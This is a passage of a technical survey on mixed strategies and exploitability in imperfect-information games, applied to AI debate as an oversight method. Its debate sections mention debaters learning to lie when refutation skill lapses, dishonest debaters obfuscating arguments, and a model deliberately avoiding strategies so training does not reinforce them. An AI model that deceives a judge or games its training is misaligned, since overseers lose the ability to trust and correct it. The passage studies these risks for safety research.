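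Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets each. One is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges, played on 3×3 boards with the opponent's pieces hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another under the classical rules, but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

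They score a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and average the exploitability of the two players, so a figure of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 in winning probability. After 512 iterations, the methods that store a full table of probabilities had the following exploitability:

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| fictitious play | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
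| CFR | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| discounted CFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| predictive CFR+ | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |

Hidden moves don't always call for mixing. In the classical version of 3×3 Dark Hex, Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins, even though it never sees where the opponent has moved. The abrupt rules change what happens after a failed move. Under them, that strategy no longer works, and the first player needs randomness to secure a winning probability of even about 0.69, the most it can guarantee. The game has no chance moves and no draws, so a fixed strategy either beats every reply or loses to some reply with certainty. Neither player can guarantee a win in the abrupt version, so every fixed strategy there has a guaranteed winning probability of 0.

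When actions are sentences, there are too many to store a weight for each. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies regret minimization for this case, with AI debate as its motivating example. It assumes the player can call an "oracle", such as a language model, that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. An exact oracle isn't enough in general to achieve low regret efficiently. If the oracle instead adds random noise to each action's total past payoff before picking the largest, the expected regret over T rounds with N actions is on the order of √(T ln N). This bound depends on N only through its logarithm, as in Lipton and Young's theorem on short lists. The noise also makes the player's strategy mixed, so the opponent must not be able to predict it.

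### Mixing a population of saved policies

A population method keeps old policies and chooses among them, without weighting them all equally. The double oracle algorithm, by Brendan McMahan and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Build a table showing how each saved policy of one player does against each saved policy of the other.
2. Solve this small game for its equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture.
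4. Add it to the population and start again.

To play, the agent draws one policy from its final mixture and uses it for the whole game. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the version that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to find the best responses.

The mixture's exploitability converges to zero, but possibly very slowly. In the certificate game, the yes-prover needs at least three policies to reach the referee's threshold and eight to play optimally, and each policy requires a complete training run. A game with thousands of certificates, each slightly easier to attack than the last, would require far more training.

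PSRO did poorly in the experiments by Rudolph and colleagues. In Abrupt Dark Hex, half of the 50 settings they tried produced the maximum exploitability of 1, and only about a tenth got below 0.75. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in classical Dark Hex, the only one of the five games known to have a deterministic winning strategy. One would expect a small population to be enough there, since a single good policy solves the first player's problem.

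### Optimistic updates

Averages and populations leave the learning rule alone and change which policy the agent plays. An optimistic update changes the rule, using a forecast of the opponent's next move in place of its last one. If payoffs have just risen from u_old(i) to u(i), the player assumes that they will rise by the same amount again:

new probability of i ∝ old probability of i × e^(η·(2u(i) − u_old(i))).

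In matching pennies, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one. The table shows both players after 17 updates from the same start, with η = 1. The last row uses the regularized rule from the next subsection, with regularization strength 0.2.

| Rule | Even's chance of heads | Odd's chance of heads | Divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| optimistic | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.0004 |
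| regularized | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.011 |

Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved that the current policy itself converges under the optimistic rule if the zero-sum game has a single equilibrium and the step size is small enough. This is consistent with the negative theorems, which concern learners that respond to past payoffs without a forecast.

Predictive CFR+ applies the same idea to CFR. In the results above, it was the best method in Abrupt Dark Hex, but in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe its exploitability was almost five times that of discounted CFR, so forecasting doesn't always help.

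### Regularized updates

The remedy that has worked best with neural networks is to penalize a policy, at every step, for moving too far from a reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), by Samuel Sokota and colleagues, the reference policy is called the magnet. Write q(a) for the current value of action a, π_old for the current policy and ρ for the magnet. The next policy is the π that maximizes

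(average of q(a) under π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old).

The last term limits the size of each step, and α sets the strength of the pull toward the magnet. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ [π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η·q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With α = 0, this is the multiplicative-weights update. With α > 0 and a uniform magnet, it is the same update followed by a step back toward the uniform mixture. In matching pennies with η = 1, the multiplicative-weights update moves nearby policies about 12% farther from equilibrium each round. Setting α = 0.2 then divides that distance by 1.2, so the policies move about 7% closer each round instead. A uniform magnet has nearly the same effect as an entropy bonus, a standard option in policy-gradient software that rewards spreading probability over many actions.

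The price is a bias toward the magnet. A policy that has settled down under this rule satisfies

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · e^(q(a)/α),

so every action keeps some probability, however bad it is. Suppose the certificate game has 1,000 possible strings, of which 8 are valid, and both provers learn with a uniform magnet. With α = 0.1, the yes-prover sends a valid certificate 99% of the time. With α = 0.2, it does so only 54% of the time. If there are a million possible strings, even α = 0.1 gives just 15%, because the invalid strings are individually unlikely but vastly outnumber the valid ones.

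*NashDreamer* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees. MMD with a fixed magnet converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players rarely make serious mistakes but still make some, so some exploitability remains. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) converges to an exact equilibrium. It builds the penalty for departing from a reference policy into the payoffs and gives the opponent whatever the player loses, so the game stays zero-sum. Once the players' policies settle, they become the new references, and the process repeats.

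A theorem in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) helps explain why improving the reference works. If the magnet strategies have exploitability ε, the largest payoff is r and the entropy-based regularization has strength α, the solution of the regularized game has exploitability at most

ε + r · √(4ε/α).

With r = 1 and α = 1, the bound is 0.21 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.02 for ε = 0.0001. It is zero when the magnet is an equilibrium, so a learner with a good enough magnet doesn't have to weaken the pull toward it.

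Julien Perolat and colleagues used R-NaD to train DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts at Stratego in 2022. Stratego is far too large to compute exploitability, so the evidence for DeepNash's strength comes from its results against opponents. A later agent, Ataraxos, combined regularized self-play with search during the game, and Fan and Farina describe it as "vastly superhuman". *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ataraxos's developers started with strong regularization and reduced it gradually, which kept the policy from losing its randomness too early.

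### How exploitable trained networks are

For years, researchers assumed that generic policy-gradient methods could not handle imperfect information and built more elaborate algorithms on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the generic methods had just been run with bad settings. They compared seven algorithms on their five games. Three of the algorithms were generic policy-gradient methods: MMD, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a variant of PPO. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings, three times each, for 10 million steps. They then ran each of the five best settings ten more times from new random starts, for a total of 7,000 runs.

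The elaborate algorithms did not outperform the generic ones in any of the five games and were usually much worse. The generic algorithms performed about equally. The entropy coefficient made a large difference, with the best average results between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who used PPO with these defaults would have trained policies with too little randomness and could have blamed self-play for the poor results.

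Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each elaborate method, and that longer training might change the ranking.

Fan and Farina used three of the same games to measure the effect of regularization strength. They tested each of five algorithms with several initial coefficients, which declined during training. The table gives the average exploitability of PPO and of their own method, VRPO.

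| Initial coefficient | Abrupt Dark Hex: PPO | VRPO | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe: PPO | VRPO | Liar's Dice: PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.232 | 0.148 | 0.325 | 0.173 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.226 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.107 | 0.182 | 0.129 |

Too little or too much regularization raises exploitability. The best coefficient depends on the algorithm, and a poor choice can outweigh the advantage of a better algorithm. For example, VRPO with a coefficient of 0.02 is worse than PPO at almost any setting.

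VRPO reduces the noise that mixed equilibria create in training. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens afterwards, including later moves that the players draw at random. If Even shows heads and Odd tosses a fair coin, Even sometimes wins and sometimes loses, although heads is no better or worse than tails. In most single-player problems this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but at a mixed equilibrium it persists because the players keep randomizing. VRPO trains a second network, which receives the hidden information during training, to predict the payoff of every possible move. It then averages over the possible later moves instead of relying on the one that was drawn. This lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with the tuned alternatives.

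An exploitability of 0.086 in Abrupt Dark Hex is more than a hundred times that of predictive CFR+ in the same game. It amounts to about 0.04 in winning probability per player, which a referee with a comfortable margin could tolerate. But these games are tiny compared with Stratego or a debate, and nobody knows how exploitability grows with game size.

Maidment and colleagues tested what happens when most actions are useless. In one of their games, a player chooses rock, paper or scissors by walking to the matching square on a 5×5 grid, and forfeits if it reaches no such square within four steps. Nearly every walk fails, so a uniform magnet mostly pulls the policy toward forfeiting. Strong regularization wasted training on forfeits. By the time it had weakened enough for the forfeits to stop, it was too weak to keep the policy mixed, and the policy settled near a single action.

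Their remedy, EMAgnet, uses a moving average of the policy's own past weights as the magnet. After each update, with a small step τ,

magnet weights = (1 − τ) · magnet weights + τ · current weights.

The magnet gradually puts less probability on useless actions but keeps it on the useful ones that the policy has recently cycled through. Maidment and colleagues ran each method from 24 random starts and measured exploitability exactly. Payoffs differ between games, so figures are comparable only within a row.

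| Game | Uniform magnet, linear decline | Uniform magnet, power-law decline | EMAgnet, current policy | EMAgnet, magnet policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| the same, with a forfeit option | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| the same, on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

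The moving magnet showed no advantage in the plain game, since the differences in the first row are not statistically significant, but it did show one when a single useless action was added. In four of the nine games tested, the magnet was significantly less exploitable than the current policy. This resembles the older theorems on averages, but those apply to averaged strategies, and no theorem guarantees that averaging a network's weights has the same effect.

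Exploration can also interfere with learning the right mixture. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) speeds up training on long games by starting some of them partway through, and finds that this can bias the equilibrium the players learn. It also proposes a way to reduce the bias. A likely reason for the bias is that the odds of each hidden state depend on how play reached that point, and an artificial start changes them.

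### Making a stochastic policy greedy

Developers often remove randomness from a policy after training. They may purify it, so that it always takes its most likely action, or threshold it, setting small probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. The effect on exploitability depends on why the policy was random.

Purifying a policy greatly increases its exploitability when the randomness is essential. Even's exploitability is 0.01 when Even shows heads with probability 0.51, and it rises to 0.50 when Even always shows heads. In Abrupt Dark Hex, no fixed strategy guarantees a positive probability of winning, so purifying even a perfect policy raises the first player's exploitability from 0 to 0.69 in winning probability.

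Removing randomness can help if it is left over from training. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh studied poker agents that solve a simplified version of the game and then play the full one, so small probabilities in their solutions may be artifacts of the simplification. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) reports that some thresholding reduced the exploitability of a limit hold'em agent, and that purifying improved results in random 4×4 games that the player had solved through 3×3 simplifications. The tests on those small games measured performance against only one equilibrium opponent, and a purified strategy that does well against an opponent that doesn't adapt can still lose badly to one that does.

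A small probability can also be part of the equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives an equilibrium for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. In it, the first player opens with a bet 7.4% of the time when holding a jack, the worst card, and about 75% of the time with a queen or a king. A threshold of 10% would remove the jack bluff, and an opponent who knew this could rule out a jack after every opening bet.

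In some poker situations, a player loses very little by giving up randomness. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) computes the least exploitable deterministic strategies for several endgames of no-limit hold'em and finds that they keep at least 98.26% of the game's value. One reason may be that private cards can take the place of coin tosses. A player who bluffs with exactly those weak hands that contain a heart follows a fixed rule, but an opponent who can't see the cards can't predict the bluffs. A prover that receives private random questions might use them in the same way, but in the certificate game it has no private random input. The endgame strategies came from optimizing over all deterministic strategies, so always taking a trained policy's most likely action could do much worse.

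Direct measurements of trained networks' exploitability are scarce. Fan and Farina computed exploitability in their small games without changing the networks' probabilities. For no-limit hold'em, they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.1 to suppress bad moves that still had some probability because of regularization, such as opening by betting everything. The agent then beat the strong poker program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. This result doesn't show whether the lower temperature made the agent easier or harder to exploit.

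### The stability claim for AI debate

Ordinary self-play is not stable around mixed equilibria. Bailey and Piliouras proved that the simplest such learner moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium even if it starts right next to it. Irving and colleagues had hoped for stability in 2018, when they suggested that some form of gradient descent, such as self-play, could find approximate equilibria of the debate game.

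Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge, but took encouragement from the success of programs for Go, chess and other games. Go and chess have perfect information, so that success is little evidence that self-play can learn to mix strategies. Irving and colleagues also warned that debaters who both learn to be honest might lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, which would make lying advantageous again.

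This can happen even if every statement in the debate is public. Suppose the first debater either argues honestly or lies, and the second either keeps up its skill at refuting lies or lets it lapse. Suppose also that a network of limited size pays for this skill by arguing slightly worse in honest debates. With invented numbers, the first debater's chances of winning might be:

| | Second debater keeps the skill | Second debater lets it lapse |
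|---|---|---|
| First debater is honest | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First debater lies | 0 | 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the first debater lies with probability 1/11 and the second keeps the skill with probability 5/11. Since this equilibrium is fully mixed, multiplicative weights would spiral away from it, with long honest periods followed by bursts of successful lying. If keeping the skill carried no penalty, honesty with the skill intact would be an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a debater facing an opponent who never lies does equally well without the skill. Training would then not reward restoring the skill if it faded.

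Irving and colleagues suggested a population method, training against a pool of earlier opponents, and noted that it offers no guarantee. Results since 2018 give more support to regularization, which makes the current policy provably converge in two-player zero-sum games when the learner can store and update its strategy exactly. For neural networks, Fan and Farina point out that no general convergence theorem exists for PPO or for their own method, so the evidence for regularization there is measured exploitability in small games.

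Stability would not by itself make the debaters honest, either. In the example above, a uniform magnet with α = 0.1 gives the learners a stable point, but the first debater lies there about 14% of the time, compared with 9% at the true equilibrium, because the magnet pulls toward every available option, including lying.

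## Experiments with language models and AI debaters

A debater needs to randomize only if the debate format hides something that affects what it should say. Experiments on how well language models randomize therefore matter only for such formats.

### Which debate formats call for mixing

In turn-based debate with a shared transcript, the debaters may be uncertain only about how the judge will react. The proof for public messages shows that the honest debater can use a fixed strategy in that case.

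Irving and colleagues tried this format on pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw a digit and gave it different labels, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw six pixels in all. Before each move, both players searched 10,000 continuations and played the move the search had visited most, so they did not deliberately mix strategies. The judge recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the liar had to name its false label in advance, the judge chose correctly after 88.9% of debates.

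If both models instead write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds, a debater's best statement may depend on what the opponent is writing, just as Even's best choice in matching pennies depends on Odd's, and Odd's on Even's.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed a format between these two, in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turns. The argument has perfect information, so each pair of answers leads to a definite result under good play, and choosing an answer becomes a one-move zero-sum game. If the true answer beats every other answer, always giving it is optimal. The debaters need to mix if the answers beat each other in a cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in front of a particular judge, the debaters are playing rock-paper-scissors, and each gives the true answer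 only a third of the time.

In the model that Kovařík and Carey study most closely, no such circle arises. The answer is a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters reveal facts that move the judge's estimate up or down. The final estimate may depend on who speaks first. If it is 0.4 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the optimal answers are exactly those from 0.4 to 0.6, so a debater can always answer 0.5 instead of randomizing. If the debate is too short, the true answer may lie outside this range.

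The judge questions the debaters in private in both the certificate game and Kol and Raz's protocol for checking a computation, but only the certificate game requires mixed strategies.

### Cross-examined copies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let the debaters and the judge question extra copies of either model. These copies cannot communicate with each other. In practice, a copy can be the same language model with the earlier debate removed from its context. The models debate the outcome of a long computation, which represents any set of written instructions with steps that may require human judgment. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than the computation requires, while the judge does far less.

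In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step, debater B names one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. Every step passes if A is right, and B can find a mistake by carrying out the computation if A is wrong. The honest debater therefore always wins with a fixed strategy, even though the copies cannot see each other's exchanges.

This protocol assumes that people always give the same judgment on the same question. If judgments vary, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each uncertain step so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it, for computations that are not too sensitive to small changes in those judgments, by having the debaters draw each outcome together:

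1. A states the probability p that the step comes out as 1.
2. A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
4. The step counts as 1 if the remainder is at most p, and as 0 otherwise.
5. B may stop the debate and accuse A of misstating p. The judge then compares p with a sample of human judgments.

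Suppose p is 0.5 and the honest debater always sends 0.3. An opponent who wants a 1 sends 0.9, which makes the sum 1.2 and the remainder 0.2. An opponent who wants a 0 sends 0.4, which makes the remainder 0.7. The opponent controls every step. If the honest debater draws its number uniformly instead, the remainder is uniform whatever the opponent sends, and the step gives 1 half the time.

In this protocol, the honest strategy has to be random. It wins with probability at least 3/5 against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used a computer to check a version of the proof in which the random numbers come from an outside source. The debaters then only state and check probabilities, so the honest debater doesn't need to keep any number unpredictable.

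### Stating a probability instead of guessing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which arises in recursive debate. In this format, A splits a claim into q subclaims, B disputes one of them, and they repeat this for d rounds. A can exploit the format with an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

For example, suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into q ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor is infeasible, so B can do little more than pick ranges at random. Over d rounds, this exposes the flaw with probability 1/qᵈ, which is one debate in 1,000 for ten ranges and three rounds.

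In the new protocol, B, the estimator, states a probability for each subclaim. A, the prover, must then point to a probability that is too high or too low. In the example, B says that each range contains a factor with probability 1/q. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably identify an error worth exploiting. When the protocol needs a random outcome, it draws one from B's stated probabilities with its own trusted source of randomness. Although B states probabilities, its strategy is a fixed function, so it could give the same numbers every time and publish them in advance.

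The analysis uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover, as leader, commits to a strategy and the estimator, as follower, chooses a best response to it. An honest prover answers every question correctly and succeeds against any estimator, but the honest estimator is built to suit a particular prover, much like the second prover in Kiwi and colleagues' game, who has read the first prover's plan. The theorem treats the prover's strategy as a function, so it doesn't directly cover a prover that secretly draws one of several strategies after the estimator is fixed.

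The theorem also assumes that the honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. Under these conditions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium of this kind. The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability that caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

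| Format | What the analysis assumes or proves | Honest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| turns with a shared transcript | Nash equilibrium, reached by optimal play | fixed |
| simultaneous answers, then turns | Nash equilibrium | fixed if the true answer beats all others |
| simultaneous statements | Nash equilibrium | may have to be mixed |
| cross-examination with constant human judgments | certain win against every opponent | fixed |
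| cross-examination with varying human judgments | win with probability at least 3/5 against every opponent | random, unless the protocol supplies the random numbers |
| prover-estimator debate | Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading | fixed, with random draws made by the protocol |

### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on an AI research agent trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one makes four main claims:

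- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent rarely gives wrong answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate a few errors.

The equilibrium is between complete trained policies, so it can include random play. It must be global, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy, including one it never tried in training. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", which they say nobody yet knows how to obtain reliably.

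One of their safeguards depends on randomness in another way. A version of the agent debates each finished research paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If the debaters always produce the same text from the same prompt, repeating the debate provides no additional check on the paper.

### What sampling temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token a probability p, and the sampling software adjusts these probabilities according to a temperature T:

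new probability ∝ p^(1/T).

Temperatures below 1 favor the likeliest tokens. In the limit of temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the likeliest token.

Suppose a yes-prover in the certificate game names one of the 8 valid certificates with a single token. It gives one certificate probability 0.3 and the other seven 0.1 each. At temperature 0.5, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the original ones, which are 0.09 for the first certificate and 0.01 for each of the others. The most likely certificate then has probability 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56, so the yes-prover's guarantee is about 0.44.

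| Temperature | Probability of the likeliest certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 |

This prover is good enough for a referee with a threshold of 2/3 at temperature 1, but not at 0.8. Using a debater at a different temperature from the one it was trained at changes its policy. Raising the temperature isn't a safe remedy, because it also makes invalid certificates more likely.

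The effect of temperature is less regular when a certificate takes several tokens, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and then picks evenly among four certificates. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B, which leads to a single certificate. The B certificate is the most likely, so the guarantee is 0.6. At temperature 0.5, the model starts with B only 31% of the time, and the guarantee rises to 0.69. Under greedy decoding, the guarantee is again 0.

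### Playing against a copy of itself

In self-play, both debaters are the same network. Under greedy decoding, the network's output depends only on its input, so a debater that knows its opponent's prompt can find the opponent's move by running itself on that prompt. In matching pennies, Odd would find Even's choice this way and show the opposite side of the coin.

If the software samples at random, a copy of the debater can work out the probability of each output but not which one will be drawn. The sampler's random numbers therefore act as the debater's secret seed. They stop being secret if the software starts both debaters from the same known seed, for instance to make an experiment reproducible.

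Irving and colleagues suggested sharing internal activations in debates with a shared transcript. When moves are simultaneous or private, sharing activations can reveal a model's move to its opponent, because the model may choose the move before announcing it.

Copies of a model on the same side need a shared secret seed, as in the certificate game with two copies, because greedy decoding would make them predictable and independent sampling would let them disagree.

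### Can language models randomize when asked?

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested separately whether models can carry out a given mixed strategy and whether they choose a good one. The six models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three with public weights. In the first test, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The prompts used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, each in 12 versions that varied the letters and their order. In some runs, the model could request random numbers between 0 and 1.

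The table shows, in percentage points, how far the models' choice frequencies were from the stated probabilities when the models reasoned before answering. A perfect randomizer would also show some error, because each frequency comes from a limited number of answers.

| Model | Without random numbers | With random numbers | Perfect randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
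| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Without random numbers, the models almost always chose the likelier letter. Luna, for example, chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 answers. Always choosing the likelier letter gives an average error of at least 15.4 points. Yang and Zhang had already found in *Failure to Mix* (2025) that language models struggle to answer with desired probabilities.

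Reasoning made some models more predictable. Qwen's error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Higher temperatures made Qwen's immediate answers less extreme but didn't make any of the three open models match the stated probabilities.

Showing a model its earlier choices didn't produce independent draws either. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. In a repeated game, an opponent who noticed the frequent switching could predict most moves.

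### Choosing a mixture in a game

For the second test, Foster used a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Row tries to match Column's choice, and Column tries to avoid a match. Column earns a base prize u for a match and 2u for a mismatch. Row earns u for a mismatch, 2u for matching on Bottom and k times u for matching on Top, where k is 2, 4 or 8.

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because this makes Column indifferent between its two choices. The larger prize instead changes Column's strategy. Column should play Left, the side that matches Top, with probability 1/k.

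When the models reasoned without random numbers, their choices depended on their own prize. With k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers as Row. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, people chose Top 96% of the time. In a sample of answers that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. One Gemma answer included the point that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, but continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

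Averages over many prompts can hide predictable play. With k = 2, Gemma as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 answers. It played Top exactly 50% of the time because half the prompts listed Top first, but an opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted every move.

Random numbers helped the models that used them. Haiku requested one in nearly every game. Gemma requested one in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where the prizes were equal, but in only 7% at higher values of k.

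To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster used half of the answers to each prompt to find the best reply and the other half to test it, which avoids mistaking chance patterns for weaknesses. With random numbers available, opponents of Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron could still earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. For Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. With k = 4 or 8, the opponent's gain need not equal the model's loss, so these percentages are not exploitability as defined for zero-sum games.

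### Writing a random string first

A model without a random-number tool can use its own sampling as a source of randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. For rock-paper-scissors, it might write "k7Q", add the standard character codes 107, 55 and 81 to get 243, and divide by 3. The remainder is 0, which stands for rock.

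This works because adding many slightly biased characters almost cancels the bias. Let M be the number of options and δ the distance between uniform and the distribution of one character's remainder, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If M is prime and the n characters are independent, Misaki and Akiba show that the distance from uniform for the final choice is at most

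(√(M − 1)/2) · (2δ)ⁿ.

With three options and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.007 for five characters and 0.00007 for ten. The bound gives no protection if δ is 1/2 or more, or if the model computes its choice from only the first character.

In tests on five models, the method brought choice frequencies much closer to their targets. When DeepSeek-R1 had to choose evenly among three options, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, fell from 0.106 to 0.005, compared with 0.003 for an ordinary random-number generator. Misaki and Akiba also had the model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Unlike the model, the programs saw all earlier moves. The model's average score was close to zero with the string method and lower when it was simply told to play randomly.

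An unexploitable player would score close to zero, but a score near zero in a short match doesn't rule out a small bias. A player who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each loses an average of 10 points per 100 games to an opponent who always plays paper. Chance alone makes the score over 100 games vary by about 8 points either way.

The string is a secret seed, so the opponent must not be able to read the model's reasoning before choosing its own move. A string can also be complex without being secret. Misaki and Akiba found that longer reasoning produced more complex strings even at temperature 0, but an opponent with a copy of the model and the same prompt could reproduce those strings, even if they look random.

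### How training reduces randomness

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares base and aligned language models at rock-paper-scissors, at temperature 1. Base models are trained only to predict text, and aligned models are then trained further on instructions and human preferences. The opponent sees the model's probabilities for each move and plays the best reply. In some rounds, every aligned model tested became more deterministic than the base models ever did. Playing against this opponent is more informative than playing against a pattern-seeking program, because it measures the expected score the model can guarantee in that round.

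Training on a judge's scores can have this effect, as a simple example shows. Suppose the training penalizes departures from the original model with strength α, as in the regularized methods described earlier. The trained model then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/α). Suppose also that the original model chooses evenly among 8 valid certificates, and the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher because its layout is neater. With α = 0.1, the trained model sends the neat certificate 28% of the time, which lowers its guarantee from 0.875 to 0.72. With α = 0.02, it sends that certificate 95% of the time and guarantees only about 0.05. No opponent takes part in this training, so becoming predictable doesn't lower the model's score.

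Misaki and Akiba list several remedies that other researchers have tried. Some reward diversity directly during reinforcement learning, some favor rare but good answers in preference training, and some separate the entropy bonus from the penalty for drifting from the original model. These methods preserve variety but aren't designed to reach an equilibrium, which may require playing some moves more often than others. In Foster's game with k = 8, for example, Column should play Left only one time in eight.

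### Greedy and noisy debaters compared

Chen and colleagues, whose theory of regret minimization with noisy oracles appeared in the previous section, also ran a debate experiment. They drew 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. The debaters took turns for up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave them its estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct.

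Chen and colleagues compared four settings:

- In the control, all three models used greedy decoding.
- With reward noise, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with random errors added, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- With debater sampling, the debaters wrote at temperature 0.8.
- The combined setting used both changes.

No debater ran the regret-minimizing algorithm from the theory. The noise and the temperature were stand-ins for the noisy oracle that the algorithm calls.

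All three changes raised the judge's accuracy, and the combined setting raised it most. A one-tailed test comparing that setting with the control gave p = 0.045. With 100 debates in each setting and accuracy near one half, that p-value corresponds to about 12 more correct answers in the combined setting.

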